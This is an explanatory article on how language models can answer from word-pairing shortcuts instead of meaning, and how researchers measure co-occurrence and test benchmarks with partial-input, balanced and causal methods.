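# Word Co-occurrence as a Shortcut in Language Models: How to Test Whether a Score Rests on It

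## What a word-pairing shortcut is

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and people judge it mostly by the share of questions it answers correctly. A model can reach a correct answer through a word-pairing shortcut, which means giving the word that usually appears near the question's words without using the question's meaning. For example, "sky" and "blue" occur together so often in English that a model could answer "What colour is the sky?" with "blue" from the pairing alone. A model with detailed knowledge of skies would also answer "blue", so a marker who sees only the answer cannot tell which model gave it.

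One example comes from visual question answering, where a program answers questions about photographs. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) considered a model that answers "blue" based on the question while giving little weight to the photograph. They searched VQA v2, a widely used collection of such questions, for simple rules that predict the answer from the words and objects present, and found about 1.12 million. Around 50,000 of these rules use only the words in the question. One rule predicts "white" whenever the question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow", in any order. It matches 95 training questions and gets about 91% of them right. It does better on a separate validation set, where it gets 88 of the 92 matching questions right. One of its errors is on a question about the colour of a snow suit, which is pink.

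A rule that consists of four words and ignores their order would get nearly full marks on this part of the test. An ordinary test set contains too few snow suits to expose the rule.

Newer systems do better on this point. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured pictures of familiar objects, such as turning a red strawberry blue, and asked three models that handle both images and text "What color is this strawberry?" All three named the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time, within about four percentage points of their scores on the original pictures. They did worse when asked "What color are most strawberries?" The models answered at least 84% of such questions correctly with the original pictures, but only between 38% and 47% with the recoloured ones, because they often named the colour in the picture. Here the picture overrode the association,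 which is the reverse of the mistake in the sky example.

### Cues, shortcuts and a horse

A cue is a surface feature of the input, such as a word or a word pair, that predicts the answer but doesn't guarantee it. For example, "snow" is a cue for "white". A shortcut is a rule that relies on a cue. It works on the usual test items but fails when the cue predicts a wrong answer. This definition follows Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't carry over to harder conditions.

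"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test that draws its pictures from the same source as the training set can't show which rule the network learned, however large the test is. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the rule people had in mind.

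An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse started tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when he straightened up. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule from animal psychology that a system should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. Anyone interpreting a score therefore has to check whether a shortcut would have produced it. The rule leaves open the possibility that neural networks have high-level abilities, and Geirhos and colleagues add that networks may well acquire them.

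### Why predicting text rewards pairings

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes how language models are trained. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Some older models, such as BERT from 2018, fill in hidden words in a sentence instead. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on human preferences between responses, before the public uses it.

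Because a base model has not learned to follow instructions, researchers often test it without asking it anything. They compare the probabilities of whole sentences. A sentence probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

"The sky is blue" and "The sky is green" differ only in the last word, so the difference in their scores depends only on how probable "blue" and "green" are after "The sky is". If two sentences differ near the beginning, the change can also alter the probability of every later word, so the difference in scores can reflect more than the changed word's own probability.

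Learning a rule of grammar, a fact, a cliché or a habit of newspaper writing can all lower a model's prediction error, whatever the reason a word is likely. For this reason, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that understanding these systems has to start from the problem they were trained on, which is predicting the next word in Internet text. A pairing that holds nine times in ten is well worth learning by that standard. The tenth case adds to the error, but the model has to learn a further regularity to get it right, and training pushes it only weakly to do so because such cases are rare.

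The regularities also reflect how often people write about something, which differs from how often it happens. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a person breathing and a person dying. At any given moment, breathing is far more likely, but text mentions dying more often because readers already know that people breathe. Linguists call this reporting bias. Across word pairs in general, frequency in text correlates with plausibility, but for infrequent pairs the correlation is close to zero.

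Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of base models taken at different points in training. For words in ordinary sentences, they compared the model's probability with three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the words around it. Together, these simple regularities explained up to 98% of the variation in the model's probabilities. That figure is the top of the range and comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters. It is also an average over ordinary prose, where the expected word is mostly the correct one, so a model could match the three quantities almost everywhere and still depart from them in occasional cases like the snow suit.

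*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) follows models as they learn, from speech addressed to children, to connect a thing in a scene with the word for it. It measures co-occurrence, which is how often the word and the form representing the thing appear in the same stretch of text. The models' progress on a word tracked co-occurrence early in training, but not later. At least for this task, relying on word pairings seems to be more an early stage of learning than a limit on it.

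A model can use a pairing without making a mistake. In a coherent text, the next word is usually close in meaning to the words before it, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, and sensitivity to that closeness may be part of how models make predictions that fit the real world. People also benefit from context and recognise an object faster where they expect to see it, but their judgements suffer much less when the context is missing than those of the image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues discuss. A pairing does harm when it outweighs something in the question that settles the answer. A pairing also differs from a fact, and experiments with purpose-written training text, such as those in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), can separate the two.

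### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from the training corpus. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives an invented example in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears with "Toronto" more often than with "Ottawa" in its training corpus. The paper also reports real errors by GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Given a sentence about who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J preferred Google to the correct answer, Nokia. In its training corpus, Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. A single case like this cannot establish that the counts caused the error, but it illustrates what to count, which is the number of documents the subject shares with each candidate answer.

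Other cues exist only in a particular test, or in the examples that developers use to fine-tune a model (train it further for one task). Geirhos and colleagues cite the case of BERT, which scored above chance at picking the correct line of argument in one collection because the word "not" hinted at the answer. That connection was specific to the collection and does not hold in English at large. Some imbalances come from the world rather than from careless writing. Photographs of cows mostly show grass because cows mostly stand on grass, and collecting more photographs does not change that.

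The prompt can also supply a cue. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They wrote 109 such prompts, paired each with a control that lacked the suggestive word, and checked which continuation was closer in meaning to that word. If the word had no influence, the continuation of the prompt containing it would be closer half the time. In all 13 models, the newest from 2024, it was closer more often than that, between 61.2% and 85.5% of the time depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally showed a stronger effect than their base models. It is unclear whether to call this an error, since "He works as a" has no right answer and a novelist might want the echo. The effect becomes a problem when a question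 has a right answer and the suggestive word points away from it.

These sources need different checks. Counts from the training corpus would not reveal the problem with "not", and rebalancing a test would not remove the link between Google and Bell Labs. Cues can also be something other than word pairs. An MIT study that Zewe described for MIT News found that models can associate a sentence pattern with a topic and answer based on the pattern, and that even the most powerful models tested did so.

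### How far from chance is far enough

Chance level is the accuracy to expect from guessing: 50% with two equally likely options, 25% with four. A guesser will rarely land on it exactly, so a score needs a margin of error before anyone can say that it differs from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share correct and n the number of questions, and multiplies it by 1.96 for a 95% interval. At chance with two options, s is 0.5, which gives

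$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

With 100 two-option questions, the margin around 50% is 9.8 percentage points, so a score of 58% is consistent with random guessing. With 1,000 questions, the margin is 3.1 points, and 58% is too high to be consistent with guessing. Scores below the band also indicate something more systematic than guessing. With 400 questions, the band runs from 45.1% to 54.9%, so a score of 38% falls below it, and an obvious possible explanation is a cue that points to the wrong option. A score inside the band doesn't prove that the model is guessing, because a model that reliably answers half the questions correctly and follows a misleading cue on the other half will also score 50%.

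Two cautions matter for the small, hand-written question sets common in this field. First, the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and five rewordings of one question are not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Second, the usual error bars around the observed score can be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The usual interval also shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right. A margin around 50% avoids this problem, but for the score itself the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software provides.

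Several kinds of test can separate a cue from the right answer. Researchers can count co-occurrences in the training corpus and check whether the model's errors follow the counts. A partial-input test removes part of the question that is needed to solve it, so a score above chance must come from cues in the remainder or from earlier exposure to the item. In a balanced set, each cue appears equally often with each answer, so a model that has only the cue scores at chance. In a conflict item, the strongest association points to a wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) contains 500 two-option questions of this kind about daily life, with tempting options taken from a large record of human word associations. Researchers also write minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one word or phrase, where only one is right or possible. A counterfactual item changes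 a fact or rule in a familiar question so that the right answer changes, while a paraphrase changes only the wording. Researchers can also train a model on controlled text to choose which pairings it encounters. Comparing a model's errors with people's gives evidence about whether it has a human-like mechanism, meaning an internal process that produces answers the way the human process does, rather than one that only gives the same answers.

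## Measuring how strongly words are paired in the training text

To check whether a model's errors follow word pairings, a researcher first has to measure the strength of each pairing. This involves choosing the word pairs, deciding how close together two words must be to count as co-occurring, counting the co-occurrences, and converting the counts into a measure of strength.

For a factual question, researchers count how often the subject appears with the right answer and with other candidates of the same kind. They need the counts for the wrong candidates because co-occurrence predicts an error only if a wrong candidate has a higher count than the right answer.

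The stretch of text within which two words count as appearing together is the window. It can be a sentence, a document, or the fixed-length sequence that a model reads at one time during training. Let c(x) be the number of windows that contain the word x, c(x, y) the number that contain both x and y, and N the number of windows in the corpus. The conditional probability of y given x is the share of x's windows that also contain y:

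$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{c(x,y)}{c(x)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the pair's count with the count to expect if the two words had nothing to do with each other:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} = \log_2 \frac{N \times c(x,y)}{c(x) \times c(y)}$$

A PMI of 0 means that the words appear together as often as chance predicts. Each additional point doubles the ratio.

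The two measures can disagree. Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 contain "sky". All the counts below are invented too.

| Word | Documents with the word | Documents with the word and "sky" | Conditional probability given "sky" | Shared documents expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 200,000 | 2,500 | 25% | 2,000 | 0.3 |
| blue | 50,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 500 | 2.0 |
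| azure | 500 | 100 | 1% | 5 | 4.3 |

"White" has the highest raw count mostly because it is common everywhere. "Azure" has the highest PMI because a fifth of its few appearances are in documents about the sky. The two rankings are in reverse order, and "blue" is first in neither. Conditional probability gives the same order as the raw count, since it divides every count by the same 10,000.

Conditional probability is the more natural choice for predicting which word a model will produce, because training rewards a model for matching how often each word follows a context. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* bases its formal account of errors on a similar ratio, which acts as a prior that the evidence in the prompt has to outweigh. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is more useful for comparing pairs made of different words, because raw counts would mostly reflect how common the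 words are.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word appears in only two documents and one of them contains "sky", that single document gives the word a PMI of 5.6 with "sky", higher than that of "azure". Two words that never occur together have no PMI, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, handled both problems by keeping only words that appeared more than 10,000 times and adding a small constant to the counts.

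### Choosing the window and matching the names

A sentence window gives fewer accidental pairs than a document window but misses facts that a text spreads over several sentences. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports training a model on Persian text after deleting every sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. The model still got many of these facts right in Persian, and it may have carried them over from English or picked them up from neighbouring sentences. Deleting the subject from the Persian text altogether lowered recall, which the researchers attribute to the lost evidence rather than the smaller corpus. A zero count at sentence level therefore doesn't show that the fact was absent from the training text.

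A document window catches these cases, but it also counts pairs of words thousands of words apart, which the model may never have read together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) checked how much this matters in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They reconstructed the sequences that OLMo, a family of models with public training data, read during training. Counts within those sequences were only about 6% lower than counts within whole documents, so for facts like the ones they studied, a document count is a reasonable substitute for a sequence count.

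Matching names can cause larger errors. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the football team and the animal, and it misses passages that call the team "the Bills". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by labeling mentions in English Wikipedia with the person, place or thing each one refers to, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then used a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages concerned the intended entity. At least 97% of the passages retrieved with their labels did, but with a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names, the figure fell to 27% as they retrieved more passages. Adding alternative names is a common way to find more mentions, but here it brought in too many irrelevant passages to be worthwhile.

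### What a count alone can answer

Kang and Choi applied document counts to four open models from 2021. Three were versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the fourth was GPT-J, with 6 billion. All four were trained on the Pile, a public corpus of 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. The questions came from LAMA, a collection of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Canada is". The test portion had 8,856 facts covering 41 relations.

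They also built a baseline without a language model, which ignores the relation in the sentence and picks the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers that occur for the relation in question, this baseline recovered about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J did. The limit makes the task much easier, since the baseline only has to choose among answers of the right type. A score of 60% on this version of LAMA is therefore no evidence that a model does more than count. The matching scores also don't show that GPT-J was counting, because the two methods could have gotten different facts right.

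Kang and Choi list other real errors besides the one about Bell Labs. GPT-J placed the creation of *La Promesse* in France (3,420 shared documents) instead of Belgium (87), and Yutaka Abe's death in Tokyo (43) instead of Kyoto (14). It also gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246) instead of Detroit (19). The last case again shows the problem with names, because the count includes the many other people called Tim Mitchell.

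Overall, in 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer had a higher co-occurrence count with the subject than the right answer did. The share was 15% where the right answer appeared in more than half of the subject's documents, and 95% in the group where it appeared least often. Kang and Choi label that group "0", but the average conditional probability in it was 0.01, so the right answers did appear with their subjects, though rarely.

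Part of this rise is arithmetic, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, most wrong answers will have a higher count, including ones picked at random. A fairer test would compare the 95% with the share for randomly chosen wrong candidates. It is more informative that GPT-J's wrong answers in the rarest group had an average conditional probability of 0.26, so they were mostly words with a substantial link to the subject. But the 38% figure leaves 62% of errors in which GPT-J chose a word whose count was no higher than the right answer's, and a preference for the most frequent partner can't explain those.

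Larger models did better overall, but they too had more trouble with rarer pairs. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the Pile as a stand-in for training data they could not inspect. Fine-tuning the smaller models did not remove the pattern, even for facts in the fine-tuning set.

### Counts and recall in later models

Studies of OLMo models have since linked pair counts to what happens inside a model. Merullo and colleagues studied how models represent relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For some relations, a single linear formula approximates how the model gets from its internal representation of "Miles Davis" to its representation of "trumpet", and the same formula works for other musicians. They scored each formula by using it to edit one subject's representation and checking whether the model's answer changed to the one for another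 subject. They call this score "causality", but it measures the effect of the edit, not of word frequency.

The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together. It correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59), so the pairing carries information beyond that in the single words. A good linear formula reliably appeared once the average pair had occurred about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter version. This held both early and late in training.

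Stars and their constellations were an exception. They appeared together only about 21 times on average, but the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples first. The linear formula worked for only 44% of them. The model evidently recalled these facts some other way, and a low count would have been a poor guide to its accuracy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its object. The logarithm of this frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact. That probability must describe groups of facts with similar frequencies, because a model either recalls a single fact or doesn't.

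For individual facts, frequency is a much weaker guide. Liu and colleagues also chose a frequency cut-off for each language and predicted that the model would recall every fact above it. These predictions were right between 60% and 84% of the time, but a constant guess can also score well. In a version of the test without facts that are spelled the same in several languages, OLMo recalled 747 of the 914 English facts, so guessing "recalled" every time would be right 81.7% of the time. The frequency rule was right 82.2% of the time. The largest gain over a constant guess in any language was about five percentage points, in Spanish. Many of the rule's misses outside English were rare facts that the model recalled anyway, mainly, according to Liu and colleagues, because it had learned them in English.

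Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on their labelled Wikipedia text. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention either one, or how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Even these cleaner counts did not fully predict accuracy. During training, the largest model learned some facts after training on ten or fewer passages that contained them, and forgot others after training on more than a thousand.

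They also put false statements in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was less likely to continue with "Rome" if the subject and its original answer had often appeared together in training. So pair counts help predict both what a model will recall and when it will contradict the prompt.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of these models, model size and the topic's frequency in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in how well the models recalled references. The study measured how common a topic was, not how often two particular words appeared together.

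Qu and Xie separated the frequency of a word pair from the frequency of its individual words when they tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. A picture containing a rare pair often contains a rare object too, so low accuracy could come from the object alone. They therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which adjusts for the frequency of each word, and calculated it from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object for CLIP to identify together with a second object. CLIP's accuracy correlated at 0.97 with the PMI of the pair, and it was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger versions of CLIP, falling from 14.8 to 13.4 points. One weakness of the test is that the program that generated the pictures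 may be worse at drawing unusual combinations.

### Whether the pairing causes the answer

These correlations don't show that a model answers from the pairing. "Paris" and "France" appear together often partly because many texts state that Paris is the capital of France. A model that had learned the fact from those statements would do better on frequent pairs, but so would a model that only gave the word most often paired with the subject. Merullo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use co-occurrence counts to estimate how often the corpus states a fact, while Kang and Choi use the same counts to measure the strength of a possible distraction.

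One way to separate the explanations is to keep the subject and change the relation so that the usual partner is no longer the right answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, wrote 194 sentence patterns that do this. For example, they changed "X worked for Y" to "X acquired Y", where the answer is still a company but probably a different one. A model that relies only on the subject will give the same answer to both. In their examples, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", but it completed "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing", although the most frequent partner of "Safari" was "Apple".

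They combined these patterns with ordinary factual sentences and estimated how much a candidate's position as the subject's most frequent partner affects the model's answer. The ideal experiment would change the corpus and retrain the model, which costs too much for large models. Instead, they drew a diagram of what they assumed influences what, and used a standard formula from causal inference:

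$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

X is whether the candidate is the most frequent partner, Y is whether the model gives it as the answer, and Z is anything that could affect both. The "do" means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighted by how common each value is. Here Z was the pair's count, grouped into five bands. Elazar and colleagues also compared each top partner with the runner-up for the same subject and sentence, so how well the corpus covers the subject can't explain the difference.

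For the smaller version of BERT, being the top partner made a word 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. Across 25 more versions, trained from different random starting points, the average was 17.8 points. On the same scale, a model that always chose the top partner would score 100, a model that always gave the correct fact would score 0.2, and untrained networks scored close to zero. The score of 0.2 means that knowing the facts would not by itself produce an effect of this size.

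The effect varied greatly between relations. Averaged over the 25 versions, it was about 58 points for both manufacturers and capitals, 2 points for places of birth, and almost nothing for occupations. It also varied between models, and was only 5.8 points when Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the same text. RoBERTa relied more on which object usually goes with the sentence pattern, whatever the subject. Counting word pairs in the text could not have revealed this difference, because the counts are the same for both models.

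The method adds a comparison that a plain correlation lacks, but it depends on the researchers having measured everything that affects both the counts and the answers. No test on the same data can confirm that they did. For instance, the word that appears most often with a subject may also be more common in general than the runner-up, and the model might favour it for that reason. The estimates come only from BERT and similar models that fill in missing words, so they may not carry over to current chat models.

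Another option is to change the pair in the question rather than the training data. Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of a second object onto ordinary photographs and asked CLIP to identify the main object. Accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower when the pasted object rarely appeared with the main one in captions. Because the main photograph stays the same, its quality and the familiarity of its subject can't account for the difference. This is good evidence that the combination affects CLIP's accuracy, but it doesn't show how CLIP uses the combination.

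### When the training text is closed

All of these counts require access to the training text, which few developers publish. Without it, researchers have to estimate the word pairings from another source.

Human association norms, like those used for the tempting options in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, are one substitute for measuring word pairs in the training text directly. Psychologists give many people a word and record the first word each person thinks of. The strength of an association is the share of people who give that response. Norms work well for everyday words like "sky", but they rarely cover the people, companies and places in factual questions. They also don't account for reporting bias, so a norm could overstate how often a model saw an obvious pair such as "banana" and "yellow".

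Word vectors cover far more words. A word vector is a list of numbers calculated from the contexts in which a word appears, and researchers measure the association between two words by how close their vectors are. But two words can have similar vectors because they fit into the same sentences, as "Tuesday" and "Thursday" do, even if they seldom appear together. A standard word vector also merges the different meanings of a name like "Buffalo", and it reflects the corpus it was calculated from rather than the language model's training text.

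An open corpus is the best choice for factual questions because it gives actual counts for the exact pairs in the test. Qu and Xie found some support for this approach when they used pair frequencies from LAION-400M to test a question-answering system built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is closed. The frequencies correlated with accuracy at 0.76 and 0.73 on two sets of questions, similar to the correlations for a system built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. This similarity suggests that large web collections share much the same distribution of common and rare pairs. An open corpus will still miss licensed or private text, anything published after it was collected, and the examples that developers use in later stages of training. These gaps matter most for rare pairs, where a few documents can change which candidate ranks first.

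If a model's weights are public but its training corpus isn't, researchers can try to estimate word frequencies from the model itself. Merullo and colleagues trained a program on OLMo to predict these frequencies from how well the linear formulas worked, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimate of an object's frequency was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Its estimates of how often two words appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. Some errors were very large. For example, it estimated that the constellation Boötes appeared 974,550 times, when the true count was 2,817.

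Errors in a proxy for pairing strength usually weaken its correlation with the model's answers. If a researcher finds no link between association norms and a model's mistakes, the norms may match the training text poorly, so the result is weak evidence that the model does not rely on word pairings. To write test questions, a researcher only needs to know which of two candidates has the stronger pairing, and can keep the items where an open corpus and a second proxy both rank the same candidate higher by a wide margin.

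## Removing or balancing the cues in an existing test

Researchers who can't count word pairs in the training text can instead change the test and see whether the score changes. They can remove part of each question, which makes a partial-input test, or add items to make the test a balanced set.

### Taking away part of the question

Many partial-input tests use natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor". The label depends on both sentences, so a model that receives only the hypotheses should score about 33.3% if the three labels are equally common.

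In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues each tested models that saw only the hypothesis. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, report that these models did much better than always giving the most common label, and that both teams attributed this to irregularities in how people had written the items. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, report that the simple text classifier Gururangan and colleagues used scored 67% on SNLI, a large inference dataset. When they repeated the test with RoBERTa, the score rose to 71.9%. The result of a partial-input test therefore depends partly on how well the model finds cues, so a low score from a weak classifier is not strong evidence that cues are absent.

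The share of items that contain a cue can also be lower than the 71.9% score, because a model that guesses on the rest would get a third of them right. If a share c of the items has a perfectly reliable cue and the model guesses on the others, then c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.719, which gives c = 0.58. If the cues are less reliable, this share could be larger.

Multiple-choice tests allow the same check. Cs-Ex is a set of false statements, each with three possible explanations of why it makes no sense. For "He drinks apple", the right choice is "Apple can not be drunk", and one of the wrong ones is "Apple cannot eat a human". In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on the explanations without the statements. Chance is 33.3%, but the smaller model scored 82.1% and the larger one 85.4%. The strongest single cue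 was the word "not". This may come from the task itself, because explaining why something makes no sense often means denying something.

Si and colleagues did something similar with reading tests, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. They fine-tuned BERT on the answer options alone, removing the passages and questions from the training items but leaving the test items complete. On RACE-H, which has four options per question, BERT scored 45.3%, compared with 64.7% after normal fine-tuning. On MCScript, which has two options per question, it scored 72.5%, compared with 87.7%. Always picking the longest option would score only 29.2% and 55.0%, so length explains little of this. BERT could not learn from these training items how to use a passage, but it did have one during the test, so its scores may overstate how well a model can do from the options alone.

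A milder change keeps every word but scrambles the order. COPA is a set of questions about causes and effects, with two options each. In one item, the premise is "I tipped the bottle" and the task is to pick the effect. The right option is that the liquid in the bottle poured out, and the wrong one is that it froze. Kavumba and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words within the options but left the premise alone, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%, where chance is 50%.

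This result is more relevant to word pairings than the others because the premise is still there, and "tipped" goes with "poured" in any order. But a person could unscramble many of these options and answer correctly, and a model might do some of that too. The 78% therefore shows that word order is unnecessary for most COPA items, but not that their meaning is.

A partial-input test can also miss cues. Kavumba and colleagues sorted COPA's 500 test items by whether RoBERTa could solve them from the options alone, and put 190 in the group with cues. When they sorted the items by whether RoBERTa could solve them from the premise and the shuffled options, that group grew to roughly 410, judging by the scores they report for each group. An options-only check can't detect a cue that pairs a word in the premise with a word in an option, so a test can pass the check and still contain many such pairs.

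### A usable cue may go unused

An answers-only model shows that a cue is available in the test, but not that a model given the whole question relies on it. Only the second model's training included the statement or premise, so it may have learned to use that information instead of the cue.

Cs-Ex gives some evidence for this objection. The larger RoBERTa scored 93.8% on complete items, 8.4 points more than it scored from the answers alone. The statement must account for at least that difference, and could account for more, since the model may also use the statement on items it could have answered from the cues alone.

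Kavumba and colleagues also split the items into 1,572 that the smaller model solved from the answers alone in all three of its runs and 449 that it didn't. With complete items, the larger model got 98.0% of the first group right and 79.1% of the second. The second figure is well above chance, even though those items were chosen for their weak cues. Some cues remained, though. The larger model got 85.4% of all the items right from the answers alone, so it must have solved at least 154 of the 449 (34%) that way, and probably more. So it seems to have used both the statement and the cues, but these numbers don't show how much it relied on each.

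One way to test whether a model uses a cue is to leave the question complete and alter the cue. Si and colleagues took BERT models that they had fine-tuned normally and replaced every wrong option with scrambled words from a sentence in the passage. They kept the passage, the question and the right option the same. Accuracy fell from 64.7% to 43.3% on RACE-H and from 87.7% to 14.5% on MCScript, even though gibberish should be easier to rule out. Some of the drop might come from confusion, because scrambled text is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. But confusion alone would move accuracy on MCScript, which has two options per question, towards 50%. Because accuracy fell far below that, BERT must have been favouring options that share words with the passage.

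### The argument task

The best-known example of balancing comes from *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), which studied the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a set of 1,970 items based on debates in the *New York Times*. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is bad.

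In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The item writers had to make each wrong warrant support the opposite of the claim. If all other search engines did redirect to Google, people would have no real choice, and Google would look like a harmful monopoly.

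The task is hard. Trained people averaged 90.9% and untrained people 79.8%. In a 2018 competition, only one system scored above 60%. BERT then reached 77% in its best run, less than three points below the untrained people, after fine-tuning on only 1,210 items. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because those items don't supply the knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the example seems to need.

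The 77% was the best of 20 runs with different random starting points. In five of them, BERT failed to learn the task at all, which sometimes happens with small training sets. The median of 71.2% better reflects BERT's usual performance.

Niven and Kao then fine-tuned BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason. This left two sentences, one of them correct, and no argument to evaluate. BERT reached 71.2% in its best run, with a median of 67.5%. Its best run reached 75.0% with the warrants and just the reason, and 73.2% with the warrants and just the claim.

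They concluded from these best runs that cues explain all of BERT's performance. The warrants alone give 71 points, the reason adds four and the claim adds two, which makes 77. This sum is unreliable because each figure is the best of a batch of runs, and two separate gains need not add up when the model has both pieces of text. The medians don't support it either, since they fell to 57.4% with the reason and 50.3% with the claim. It is safer to say that BERT can get most of its score from the warrants alone. The argument that BERT gets nothing from reasoning depends on the balanced set.

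### How much one word gives away

Niven and Kao defined three measures of the usefulness of a cue k, such as the word "not", in a test with n items.

- Its applicability, $\alpha_k$, is the number of items in which k appears in one warrant but not in the other. If "not" is in both warrants or in neither, it can't help anyone choose.
- Its productivity, $\pi_k$, is the share of those applicable items in which the warrant with k is the right one.
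- Its coverage, $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$, is the share of all items that are applicable.

In a two-option test, a cue with a productivity of 50% does no better than chance. A cue with high productivity and very low coverage is reliable but rarely appears.

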